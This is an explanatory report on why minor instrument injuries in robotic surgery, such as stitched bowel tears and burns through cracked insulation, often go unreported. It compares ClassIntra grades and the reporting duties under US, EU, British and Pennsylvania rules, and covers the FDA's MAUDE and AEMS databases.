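# Under-reporting of minor unintended damage in robotic surgery

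## Minor damage in robotic surgery and how it happens

In robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments inside the patient through a computer-controlled machine. In nearly all such operations today, the surgeon directs every movement. US regulators approved Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot in 2000. Surgeons now use robots to remove prostates, wombs and gallbladders, and to operate on the bowel, lungs and heart. By 2014 they were performing more than 570,000 da Vinci operations a year worldwide, according to *Robotic Surgery*, a case commentary by Kirkpatrick and LaGrange (2016) for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

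In robotic surgery, as in any surgery, instruments sometimes accidentally nick, burn or tear tissue. Some of these injuries are serious, but many are minor unintended damage, meaning that they need no treatment or only a small repair during the operation. The patient may never feel any effect, and there may be no evidence of the injury outside the operating room. Under-reporting is the gap between the events that happen and those entered in a reporting system. It matters because hospitals, manufacturers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on these systems to find out how safe the robots are. Much of the best evidence about under-reporting comes from surgery in general rather than robotic surgery.

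### How a surgeon-controlled robot works

Most robotic operations are a form of laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery. The team makes a few small cuts, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to create working space, and passes narrow tubes (ports) through the cuts. In ordinary laparoscopy the surgeon stands at the table and holds the long instruments by hand, whereas in robotic surgery mechanical arms hold them.

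Kirkpatrick and LaGrange describe the da Vinci as a set of three units. A tower next to the patient carries four arms, one for the camera and three for instruments. A separate cart holds the light source and image-processing equipment. The surgeon sits at a console, usually a few metres away, looks through two eyepieces at a magnified three-dimensional image, and moves a pair of hand controls. The computer filters out tremor and reproduces the hand movements at the instrument tips. According to an FDA recall record, the design aim is instrument motion that "precisely tracks" the hand controls. Foot pedals switch on the electrical energy that cuts and seals tissue, and let the surgeon change which part of the robot the hands control.

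The surgeon has two hands and the robot has three instrument arms, so one instrument often stays in place to hold tissue out of the way while the surgeon works with the other two. A bedside assistant swaps instruments and handles suction and some of the retraction. The surgeon depends on the camera image for information about the tissue, and on the assistant for anything the image doesn't show.

### Working without touch

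A surgeon who pulls on bowel by hand can feel it start to give. On most robots that sensation is weak or absent. Surgeons learn to judge force by watching how tissue reacts, but Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* that a steady pull on tissue already under tension is hard to see. Graspers, the jawed instruments that hold tissue, can crush or tear bowel in this way. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* cites laparoscopic figures of about 0.6% of patients for injury to the serosa, the thin outer layer of the stomach and bowel, and about 0.2% for perforation. The 0.6% figure is too low if surgeons left small serosal tears out of their notes.

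Newer instruments restore part of the missing sense. The da Vinci 5, launched in the United States in 2024, can use instruments with sensors that measure push and pull at the tip and relay the force to the surgeon's hand controls. These instruments received European approval in 2026, and Intuitive (2026) adds that the surgeon can also follow the forces on a live display. Kneuertz and colleagues analysed data from 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons who used them. The median force was 1.79 newtons with the feedback switched off and 1.32 newtons at the highest setting, a drop of about a quarter. (One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

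That result is evidence of gentler handling but does not establish that there was less damage. The surgeons chose their own settings, so those who turned the feedback up may have worked more gently anyway. The study, co-written by Intuitive staff, recorded no patient outcomes. It compares its forces with a threshold of 2 newtons, because grasping with more force than that injured the lungs and livers of dogs in an experiment. But the da Vinci data leave out grasping force, the squeeze between the jaws, so the comparison is rough.

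A small pilot in rectal surgery, *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, found a much larger effect, with median peak force falling from 36.19 to 10.06 newtons for one type of forceps. However, it included few operations with the feedback off for comparison. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile with those of Kneuertz and colleagues, who treated 6.5 newtons as the highest force the system quantifies.

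Other robots, including the Senhance system, have also offered touch feedback. *A roadmap for robotic-assisted sigmoid resection in diverticular disease* describes a patient whose colon perforated a week after a Senhance operation. The surgeons blamed a ruptured diverticulum, a pouch in the bowel wall, and doubted that standard laparoscopy would have prevented it. One case cannot show how useful the feedback is, and force sensors do not warn surgeons of burns.

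### Instruments outside the picture

Bringing the camera close to the tissue magnifies it but narrows the view, so the parked instrument, the shafts of the working instruments and most of the surrounding bowel can all lie outside the frame. A 2015 review of bowel injuries, *Gastrointestinal Complications of Laparoscopic/Robot-Assisted Urologic Surgery and a Review of the Literature*, concluded that mechanical injuries mostly happen outside the frame, when someone moves an instrument without seeing it or dissects tissue beyond the intended area. Surgeons can usually stitch such injuries through the same ports and rarely need to remove bowel.

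To address this cause, the review advises the team to watch every instrument as it goes in, remove instruments that nobody is using, and keep the robot's fourth arm somewhere safe and visible. These precautions also affect later reporting, because a surgeon who never brings the camera back to the injured spot won't see the damage and so can't report it.

### Current that goes astray

Many robotic instruments cut and seal tissue with electricity. In a monopolar instrument, high-frequency current leaves the tip, heats the tissue it meets, and returns through the body to a large pad on the patient's skin. In a bipolar instrument, the current passes between the two jaws. Both types have an insulated shaft, and the da Vinci's monopolar scissors also have a single-use insulating cover near the tip.

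Current can reach the wrong tissue in several ways. The 2024 review *Complications of electrosurgery* explains that a crack in the insulation acts as a second live tip and can deliver the full energy to whatever touches it. A live tip can also touch another metal instrument and electrify it. Alternating current can induce a current in nearby metal even through intact insulation, an effect called capacitive coupling. Current can also jump a gap as a spark, or arc. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange warn that the team may not recognize the resulting burn straight away.

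Damaged insulation is common and hard to see. Contemporary OB/GYN's *High Incidences of Insulation Failure Found in Robotic and Laparoscopic Instruments* (2011) reports that Mercedes Espada and colleagues tested all the robotic and laparoscopic instruments in their department with a detector that finds tiny holes in insulation. They found faults in 25 of 78 robotic instruments (32%), 21 of them bipolar, and in 13% of 298 laparoscopic instruments. Only 28% of the robotic faults were visible to the naked eye, against 69% of the laparoscopic ones. A hole found in a bench test does not show that a patient was burned, and the researchers left the clinical significance of the faults open. *Factors affecting insulation failure in reusable surgical devices* (Homma, Uehara and Saji, 2023) reports faults in 8 of 69 reusable endoscopic instruments, at a median of 5 centimetres from the tip, which is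 far enough back to fall outside a close-up view.

Stray heating also occurs at instruments that are not meant to carry current. In *Monopolar stray energy in robotic surgery*, Overbey, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) simulated a gallbladder operation in a training box with da Vinci instruments. They activated a monopolar hook while the tips of an idle grasper and the camera rested next to a sponge soaked in salt water, which stood in for tissue. The sponge warmed by an average of 18.3 °C beside the grasper and 9.0 °C beside the camera.

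The temperature rise depended heavily on the surgeon's technique. Halving the power from 30 to 15 watts cut the rise beside the grasper to 2.6 °C, and a lower-voltage cutting mode cut it to 3.1 °C. The rise was only 0.15 °C when the hook was touching tissue instead of firing into open air. A sponge has no blood flow to carry heat away, so these temperatures do not apply directly to patients. But the experiment shows that an idle grasper, which the surgeon has little reason to watch, can become the hottest place outside the target.

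There is less evidence from operations. Mues, Box and Abaza (2011), in *Robotic Instrument Insulation Failure*, recorded failures of the scissors tip cover in 454 robotic operations at one US hospital. They found 12 failures (2.6%), a quarter of which injured the patient. The team identified a failure by seeing an arc or finding an injury, so they would not have counted a cover that leaked unseen and left an unnoticed burn. Cormier, Nezhat and colleagues, in *Electrocautery associated vascular injury*, describe three of their patients in whom the insulating sheath on the scissors failed and the current injured a major pelvic vessel. Surgeons repaired two of the injuries with the robot, but the third patient needed a transfusion and emergency open surgery.

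In its *Urgent Medical Device Notification* (2013), the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, told hospitals that cleaning and sterilizing could leave tiny cracks near the tip of certain scissors. Users might not be able to see the cracks, and current might leak through them and burn the patient. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall 8 mm Monopolar Curved Scissors* (2013) covered about 132,441 instruments. Intuitive Surgical knew of one injury involving scissors later found to have such cracks, though its laboratory found no leak in that pair. It could not rule out cracks in 26 other complaints, from which it calculated a potential incident rate of 0.0024%. Because this rate is based on complaints the company received, it excludes burns that nobody noticed or reported. In the notification, the company also asked surgeons to check tissue "below" and "behind" the camera and ports, where they do not normally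 look.

### Instrument changes, collisions and unintended movement

The assistant changes instruments several times during a typical operation. Each time, the assistant inserts a long metal tool through a port toward tissue that the camera may not be showing, while the surgeon sits too far away to guide the assistant's hand. Parts can also come loose. *Retention of a Detached Robotic Scissors Tip Cover in the Abdominal Wall*, a case published in January 2026, describes a cover that slid off the scissors as the assistant withdrew them and stayed in the patient. *When seconds matter*, a 2026 review, recommends that teams inspect the instrument's jaws at every exchange and again at the end of the operation.

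The robot's arms take up space above the patient and can strike one another or the assistant. A knock outside the body can jolt the instrument inside it. An arm can also press on the patient, and Kirkpatrick and LaGrange list nerve palsy, a loss of movement or feeling, among the results. This injury is well away from the surgical field, so the surgeon at the console may not see it.

Instruments sometimes move or fire unintentionally. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a separate category of malfunction reported to the FDA, alongside arcing and broken pieces. The cause is often hard to establish afterwards. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a US lawsuit over a liver cut attributed to spontaneous arm movement. The case settled for $700,000, but the settlement does not prove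 that the arm moved by itself.

A robot can also follow commands correctly while the surgeon cannot see. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) concerns 47 console displays with outdated firmware. If both displays on a console went blank, the instruments would stay active and could touch tissue until the surgeon lifted their head from the viewer or pressed the emergency stop. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it wants from robot makers, with criteria for instrument motion, position control and visualization.

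### Errors, adverse events and their grades

Several terms for things that go wrong in surgery overlap in everyday speech, and counts that use different terms are hard to compare. An error is an action that does not go as intended, or a plan that was wrong from the start. A near miss is an error that could have harmed the patient but did not. An intraoperative adverse event is an unplanned incident related to the operation that occurs between skin incision and skin closure. It need not involve an error. A complication here means a harmful development after the operation. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, whether or not anyone is hurt.

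A grasper can illustrate all five. A surgeon who swings it across the abdomen without looking has made an error. If the grasper passes just above the bowel, that is a near miss. If it tears the bowel, that is an intraoperative adverse event. If the bowel leaks four days later, the patient has a complication. If the grasper moved while the surgeon's hands were still, the robot malfunctioned, even if the grasper touched nothing.

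Published studies do not keep to these distinctions. For instance, Dell-Kuster, Gomes and colleagues (2020) use "intraoperative complication" and "intraoperative adverse event" interchangeably in *Prospective validation of classification of intraoperative adverse events (ClassIntra)*. Their scale, ClassIntra, is still the most useful tool for grading how minor an injury is. It covers any deviation from the ideal course of the operation, including problems with the anaesthetic, and grades each one by the treatment it needs and the harm it does. It excludes wrong-site surgery and mistaken decisions to operate. The examples below for grades I to IV come from Dell-Kuster and colleagues, who give none for grades 0 and V.

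| Grade | Definition | Surgical example | Minor here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No deviation from the ideal course | The surgeon moves the bowel aside and leaves it intact | No damage |
| I | No additional treatment; no or mild symptoms | Minimal tear in the bowel's outer layer, left alone | Yes |
| II | Minor treatment; moderate symptoms that do not threaten life or cause permanent disability | Tear partway through the bowel wall, closed with stitches | Yes |
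| III | Moderate treatment; severe symptoms that could threaten life or cause permanent disability | Hole through the full bowel wall; the surgeon removes that segment | No |
| IV | Major and urgent treatment; life-threatening symptoms or permanent disability | Injury to a central artery or vein that forces removal of a long stretch of bowel | No |
| V | Death during the operation | Fatal bleeding from a torn major vessel | No |

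Minor unintended damage therefore corresponds to grade I and II events in which tissue was injured. This excludes events such as a brief irregular heartbeat, which can also be grade I but was not caused by an instrument. The team assigns the grade directly after surgery, so it reflects what people in the room had noticed by then. A burn on the bowel that looks trivial, or that nobody sees, would be graded I or 0 at that point, but it can kill the tissue beneath it and open into a hole days later.

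### A small tear in the bowel

Suppose a surgeon is using a robot to operate deep in the pelvis, with the camera close to the tissue and a grasper parked out of view. The surgeon takes control of the grasper to reposition it, and its tip scrapes a loop of bowel and makes a small tear in its outer layer. The surgeon draws the camera back, sees the tear and closes it with one stitch. The operation continues, and the patient recovers normally and goes home on the planned day. This is a grade II event in which the robot moved exactly as the surgeon directed.

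In a variant of the case, the insulating cover on the scissors is cracked. While the surgeon is cutting, current escapes through the crack and burns a small patch of bowel lying against the instrument. The surgeon stitches over the burn, the assistant fits a new cover, and the patient again goes home on time. The grade is the same, but this time a device has malfunctioned. Showing this later depends partly on whether someone keeps the old cover, which is disposable.

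Either event could enter several records:

- The surgeon could describe the injury and the stitch in the operative report, the written account of the operation in the patient's record.
- The team could assign a ClassIntra grade during the sign-out, the joint check at the end of the operation, if the hospital uses the scale.
- Anyone in the room could file an incident report, which stays inside the hospital or health service and exists so that others can learn from the event.
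- The hospital could complain to the manufacturer, which collects such complaints and searches them for patterns.
- The manufacturer, the hospital or a member of staff could send the FDA a medical device report, though the law requires one only above certain thresholds.
- The FDA would place that report in a public database, which was MAUDE until the agency launched its replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), in March 2026.
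- An operating room black box, where a hospital has one, would capture the moment in synchronized video, sound and device data, provided that the camera was pointing the right way.
- The robot could log the force at the grasper's tip, if the grasper was one of the newer force-sensing instruments.

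## What must be reported, by whom and to whom

Device laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain require manufacturers, and sometimes hospitals, to report serious harm and faults that could lead to it, but they don't require anyone to report every small injury in a robotic operation. Hospitals and health services ask their staff to report much more, mostly through policy. In Pennsylvania, state law requires hospitals to report even events that harmed nobody. Minor unintended damage is close to the reporting threshold in several of these systems, so whether anyone has to report a stitched tear can depend on a few words in a definition.

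### The US threshold for a device report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), or Part 803, places duties on manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". Hospitals and outpatient surgery centres are user facilities, but doctors' offices are not. Individual surgeons have no duty under these rules.

An injury is serious if it threatens life, permanently impairs a body function, or permanently damages a body structure. It is also serious if it "necessitates medical or surgical intervention to preclude" such permanent harm. Permanent means irreversible, and the definition excludes trivial impairment or damage.

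A device "caused or contributed" to a serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor in the injury. The rule lists failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labelling and user error as possible reasons. A hospital therefore cannot leave a serious injury unreported on the ground that the surgeon made a mistake and the robot responded correctly to the controls.

A device malfunctions if it falls short of any claim on its label, because the rule counts those claims among its specifications. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, whether or not anyone was hurt the first time. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions.

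In 2016 guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to assume that a malfunction that has contributed to one death or serious injury is "likely" to do so again, until two years pass without another case or good data show that the risk is remote. This matters for bowel burns caused by current escaping through a cracked scissors cover, because failed insulation on robotic scissors has already injured major pelvic vessels in patients described by Cormier and colleagues. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that the same fault is harmless because this time it burned only a small patch of bowel.

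### Whether one stitch counts as intervention

No malfunction caused the bowel tear, and the tear did not threaten life. It is a serious injury only if the surgeon's single stitch was an intervention needed "to preclude" permanent damage. The regulation does not make clear whether it was, and both answers are defensible.

On a broad reading, the test is what would have happened without the stitch. A weakened patch of bowel wall can open into a hole and spill bowel contents into the abdomen, and the patient can lose a length of bowel. Stitching is a surgical intervention, and the definition sets no minimum size for one and makes no exception for repairs made during the same operation. The exclusion of trivial damage does not apply here, because it concerns the damage that the stitch prevents, and a hole in the bowel is not trivial.

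A narrow reading depends on the word "necessitates". Surgeons often stitch a shallow tear as a precaution, and they leave some minimal tears alone, as in the ClassIntra example for grade I. If the bowel would probably have healed by itself, the injury did not necessitate the stitch. The rest of the definition concerns threats to life and permanent harm, which suggests that its drafters had more serious events in mind. Stitching is also a routine part of surgery, so if every unplanned stitch made an injury serious, hospitals would have to report many otherwise uneventful operations.

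The depth of the tear is probably the best guide to which reading applies. The narrow reading suits a scrape in the outer layer, while the broad one suits a tear partway through the muscle, which few surgeons would leave open. The broad reading suits the burn better than it suits the tear, because heat can kill tissue that still looks healthy when the surgeon inspects it.

In practice, whoever reviews the case decides whether to report it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, no report is due if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to a serious injury. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify. Two hospitals can therefore reach different decisions about the same stitch and both comply with the law. The hospital or company must keep the information behind the decision on file but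 does not have to send it to anyone.

Some minor events are reported. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, reviewed 265 events involving robots that help surgeons place screws in the spine, of which 163 were misplaced screws. In about 70% of those 163, the surgeon either corrected the screw during the operation or left it where it was, with no recorded harm. Reporters may have filed these events without favouring the broad reading, because a screw off its planned path can also suggest that the guidance system malfunctioned. A scraped loop of bowel does not suggest a device fault in the same way.

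### From the operating room to the FDA

The duties differ by reporter:

| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
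| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for urgent cases |
| Surgeon | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

The five-day limit applies when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked for such reports in writing.

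A hospital counts as aware of an event as soon as medical staff who work for it, or are formally affiliated with it, learn of the event. If the surgeon sees a reportable injury on Monday morning, the hospital's ten working days to report start then, whether or not the surgeon tells anyone. The hospital must have written procedures for identifying and reviewing such events. But when the surgeon has repaired an injury in a minute, the reviewers usually learn of it only if someone in the room chooses to fill in a form.

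If the hospital decides that the injury was serious, it reports it to the manufacturer. The FDA gets a copy only if the patient died or the manufacturer is unknown. The hospital also sends the FDA an annual report, due by January 1, that lists and briefly describes each reportable event of the year. A hospital that made no device reports that year can skip the annual report.

A hospital can also complain to the manufacturer about an injury or fault that it does not have to report. These complaints are the main way the company learns of malfunctions that cause no serious injury. The manufacturer is considered aware of a reportable event when any of its employees learns of it, from any source. If a company representative watching an operation saw current arc from a pair of scissors, the 30-day reporting period would begin.

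The manufacturer must then seek missing details from the hospital, evaluate the cause, and explain any gap in its report. Hospitals need to supply only what they reasonably know. The report has a field for whether the device was available for evaluation and whether the hospital returned it. If the assistant threw the cracked cover away, the company has only the staff's description and perhaps a video to work from.

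Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, private medical details and the names of people who reported voluntarily. It is not allowed to disclose which hospital made a report, except in a few situations such as enforcement. A reader of the public database can therefore see an account of a burn, often in the manufacturer's words, but usually cannot identify the hospital or find out how many operations went well there. Sending a report is not an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the event.

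The regulatory affairs society RAPS says that manufacturers supply more than 95% of MAUDE reports. Whether a minor robotic injury enters the public record thus depends on the hospital contacting the manufacturer, and then on the manufacturer deciding that the event meets the threshold for reporting. RAPS also says that nearly a third of device reports in one study were late.

Surgeons can also send a voluntary report directly to the FDA on Form 3500. The RAPS handbook chapter *North America* lists use errors and product quality problems among the subjects of voluntary reports, so a surgeon could describe the stitched tear without deciding whether it was serious. The hospital would still have to report the event itself if it met the legal threshold.

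### Summary reports

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions. To cut the volume, it lets some manufacturers combine similar malfunctions into one quarterly report. The agency formalized this Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program in 2018, and Al-Faruque (2022) describes its terms in *FDA aims to clarify device malfunction summary reporting requirements*.

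The programme covers devices in classes I and II, the FDA's lower and middle risk tiers, if the agency has declared their product code eligible. Codes less than two years old generally do not qualify. Manufacturers can join without applying, but they must still individually report every death and serious injury, any new type of malfunction, any malfunction that requires a five-day report, and any reportable malfunction that is the subject of a class I or II recall.

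If 30 scissors covers of an eligible type cracked in the same way during one quarter, without serious injury, the manufacturer could send a single summary. MAUDE would then show one entry, with 30 in the field for the number of events. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains this field and another that marks an entry as a summary. Anyone who counted entries without reading those fields would count one failure instead of 30.

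Whether a stitched burn counts as a serious injury depends on the meaning of "preclude". If the manufacturer accepts that it does, it files a separate report with a narrative of the event. Otherwise, it can include the burn in a quarterly total.

An older scheme, Alternative Summary Reporting, hid more from the public. Companies sent the FDA quarterly spreadsheets that were not published, and some of the events in them were severe injuries. The agency closed the scheme in 2019 and released millions of reports from the previous 20 years, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. Those reports are in separate download files, which an ordinary MAUDE search may miss. Kirchner and colleagues looked for alternative summaries on spine robots and found none, so the scheme does not appear to have distorted their count.

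Part 803 also lets the FDA grant a company an exemption or a different reporting schedule, at the company's request or on the agency's own initiative. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* that found the agency had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Errors in those summaries hid nearly 12,000 events. The figure covers medical devices in general, and Kenner gives no separate count for surgical robots.

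### From MAUDE to AEMS

When the FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System on March 11, 2026, it held reports on drugs, biologics, cosmetics and vaccines, but not devices. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May. Its *eMDR System Enhancements*, a schedule for companies that file reports electronically, later set the consolidation for July 27, after an outage of almost five days.

It is uncertain whether the FDA has finished the move from MAUDE, its old database. Its schedule still lists the July step under upcoming changes, and that step concerns the system that receives reports, which is separate from the public search page. On August 18, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) used MAUDE data for July, so the old database was still supplying data up to about the planned switch. openFDA, the agency's open data service, updated its device reports on November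 25, so reports are still reaching the public, but the update does not show which database they come from. Chen's industry guide *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026) described the migration as complete by the end of May, but the FDA's schedule contradicts that. Anyone who counts robotic events from the second half of 2026 should note which database they searched and when.

The main change for users will be in searching. MAUDE's search covers ten years of reports and returns at most 500 at a time. In *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that AEMS is the FDA's existing drug-report database under a new name. They expect it to take in historical device reports and process new ones in real time. In *Adverse Events Centralized*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects it to offer device records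 back to 1986 and automatic charts, if the device section works like the drug section.

AEMS does not change what anyone has to report. The thresholds, deadlines and electronic format are the same, and companies send their files to the same address. A hospital that did not have to report a stitched tear to MAUDE still does not have to report it under AEMS. FDA hopes that easier access will encourage more detailed and complete reports, but it warns that AEMS data cannot show how often an event occurs. FDA gives a similar warning on its MAUDE page and cites under-reporting as one of the reasons.

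### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, defines an "incident" as a malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, a use error due to the device's ergonomic features, inadequate information from the manufacturer, or an undesirable side-effect. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, even if temporary, or a serious threat to public health.

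Under Article 87, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat.

The European definition is narrower than the American one on user error. In the US, any user error that contributes to a serious injury counts, while in the EU the error has to stem from the device's ergonomics. If a surgeon drags a parked grasper across the bowel through inattention, the resulting tear is not an incident under the EU definition. The same tear could be one if the surgeon moved the wrong arm because the console made it hard to tell which arm was active. A manufacturer could also class small tears as an expected side-effect of grasping tissue. Article 87 exempts expected side-effects from reporting if the product information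 clearly documents them and the technical file quantifies them.

The European rule covers near misses more broadly, because the words "might have led" apply to every kind of incident. The burn variant probably qualifies, since a burn on the bowel might have led to a perforation. The American rules reach a similar result through a separate test for malfunctions.

Lesser incidents fall under Article 88, on trend reporting. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable risk. The manufacturer sets the expected level in advance and watches for departures from it.

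This is the only European device rule designed for events as small as a stitched tear, but it responds to change, so a steady run of small injuries at the expected level never triggers a report. The expected level depends partly on complaints from hospitals. If surgeons have never complained about minor tears, that level is too low, and the company cannot detect this from its complaints.

The Regulation tells member states to encourage surgeons and hospitals to report, but does not itself oblige them to. Some states, including Germany and France, require professional users to report serious incidents to the national authority.

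Europe has no public counterpart to MAUDE for individual incident reports. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, should eventually hold them, although the public will see only part of its contents. Its first modules became compulsory on May 28, 2026, and Chen notes that companies have had to enter device registration data since then. The other modules in that group cover companies, certificates and market surveillance. The vigilance module, which is for incident reports, is not yet compulsory, so manufacturers still send their reports to national authorities on a standard form.

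### Britain

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, while England, Scotland and Wales have their own. Since June 2025, manufacturers that sell devices in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, under definitions and deadlines similar to the EU's. They must also report trends. Clinicians and patients can report device problems to the agency through its Yellow Card scheme, and Scottish health staff report to a national incident centre.

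The National Health Service in England also runs a reporting system separate from device law, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which replaced an older national system in 2024. It accepts reports of any unintended or unexpected event that harmed a patient or could have done so, including stitched tears, burns and near misses. Staff grade the physical harm from none to fatal. Low harm includes events after which the patient needed only extra observation or minor treatment, so a tear closed with a single stitch would probably count as low harm if the patient then recovered normally.

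Not every event that meets this broad definition must be reported. NHS trusts must notify the care regulator of certain serious events, which they do through the same service. Recording smaller events depends on staff, whose employers expect them to do it.

England's statutory duty of candour, which requires openness with patients after harm, has a higher threshold. An NHS trust must tell the patient, apologize and follow up in writing if an unintended event resulted in death, severe harm, moderate harm or prolonged psychological harm, or could still do so. Moderate harm means significant but not permanent harm that calls for a moderate increase in treatment, such as an unplanned return to surgery or extra time in hospital. The stitched tear does not meet this threshold. The burn probably doesn't either, but a clinician who thinks it could still break down and require a second operation would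 have reason to apply the duty.

The same regulations set a different test for private hospitals in England. For them, an event also counts if the patient needed treatment to prevent an injury that would otherwise have led to one of several outcomes, including changes in the structure of the body. That wording raises the same difficulty as "preclude" in the American rules. A stitched tear could therefore trigger the statutory duty in a private hospital but not in an NHS hospital.

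Doctors also have a professional duty of candour with no such threshold. The General Medical Council expects them to tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care and has caused, or could cause, harm or distress. A surgeon who follows that guidance tells the patient about the tear, but this does not record the event in any reporting system.

### Incident reports and surgical meetings

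Most hospitals have an electronic form on which any member of staff can report an event. The reporter describes what happened, picks a category and estimates the harm. A manager or risk officer reads the report and decides whether to investigate. Hospital policies commonly cover near misses as well as injuries, so in principle this is the reporting route most open to minor unintended damage.

A risk officer who reads in an incident report that a scissors cover cracked can also send a complaint to the manufacturer and check whether the law requires a device report. If nobody files an incident report, the operative report may still mention the resulting burn, but hospitals do not routinely search operative reports for device problems. The people responsible for device reporting may therefore never learn of an injury that the surgeon fully documented in the patient's record.

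Surgical departments also hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where colleagues discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. Departments usually choose cases by outcome, such as a death, an infection, a return to the operating room or an unusually long stay. A tear that healed after the surgeon stitched it has none of these outcomes, so the team would have to nominate it, perhaps because several similar tears had occurred.

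### Pennsylvania's duty to report harmless events

About half of US states require hospitals to report certain adverse events, and most of those states limit the duty to serious harm or a fixed list of grave events. Pennsylvania's Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Act of 2002 has a much lower threshold and covers two classes of event.

A "serious event" compromises patient safety and results in death or in an unanticipated injury that requires additional health care services. An "incident" could have injured the patient but neither caused an unanticipated injury nor required additional services. The hospital must report a serious event to the state health department and to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency, within 24 hours of confirming it. It must also tell the patient in writing within seven days. The hospital reports incidents only to the Authority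 and need not write to the patient.

Individual health care workers who reasonably believe that either kind of event has occurred must also report it inside the hospital within 24 hours, unless they know that a colleague has already done so. Pennsylvania is unusual in placing a legal duty to report on the surgeon who made the tear.

The stitched tear is a serious event if the stitch counts as an additional health care service, but the statute does not define that phrase precisely enough to tell. A minimal tear that the surgeon leaves alone does not fit either definition well, because it is an injury but requires no additional service. In practice, hospitals treat it as an incident. In Pennsylvania, unlike under the federal rules, the duty to report a small injury does not depend on whether it is serious. Its seriousness affects who receives the report and whether the patient gets a letter.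 The Authority has used these reports to study robotic surgery.

### The two injuries in each system

The table below assumes that the surgeon noticed the injury, closed it with one stitch, and saw the patient recover normally.

| System | Threshold | Bowel tear from a grasper | Burn through a cracked cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital's device report | Death or serious injury | Only on the broad reading of "preclude" | Only on the broad reading, with a stronger case |
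| US manufacturer's device report | The same, plus malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated | Only on the broad reading | Yes, as a malfunction, if the company learns of it |
| Surgeon's report to the FDA | None; voluntary | Possible | Possible |
| EU serious incident (Article 87) | Incident that led or might have led to serious deterioration in health | Probably not, unless the robot's ergonomics contributed | Probably yes |
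| EU trend report (Article 88) | Significant increase in lesser incidents | Only as part of an increase, and only if it counts as an incident or side-effect | Only if the company considers it not serious and such failures increase |
| Device report in Great Britain | Close to the EU's | As in the EU | As in the EU |
| NHS learning system, England | Any event that harmed a patient or could have | Yes, probably as low harm | Yes, probably as low harm |
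| Duty of candour, NHS in England | Moderate harm | No | Probably not, unless a later perforation seems possible |
| Hospital incident report | Local policy, often including near misses | Usually expected | Usually expected |
| Morbidity and mortality meeting | Cases the department selects, mostly by outcome | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Pennsylvania | Any incident or serious event | Yes | Yes |

Both injuries are grade II on ClassIntra, but device law treats them very differently because its purpose is to find faulty products. A bowel tear caused by a grasper that was not faulty is mostly outside its scope, even though the harm to the patient is the same. The reporting systems that accept both injuries depend on hospital staff to start the report.

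### Which records a court can obtain

Lawmakers have tried to encourage reporting by keeping some records out of lawsuits. The main federal law in the United States is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It allows a hospital to send reports and analyses to a patient safety organization, which collects them from many hospitals and advises those hospitals. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends to the organization becomes "patient safety work product". With few exceptions, courts cannot order the hospital to produce it or admit it as evidence. One exception allows a judge in a criminal case to release material after a private review, if it contains evidence of a crime and the court cannot reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

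The privilege does not cover original records. A patient who sues over a bowel injury can obtain the operative report, the nursing notes and the rest of the medical record, usually by asking the hospital. The privilege does not cover the facts either, so an assistant who saw the injury can testify about it even if the incident report stays secret.

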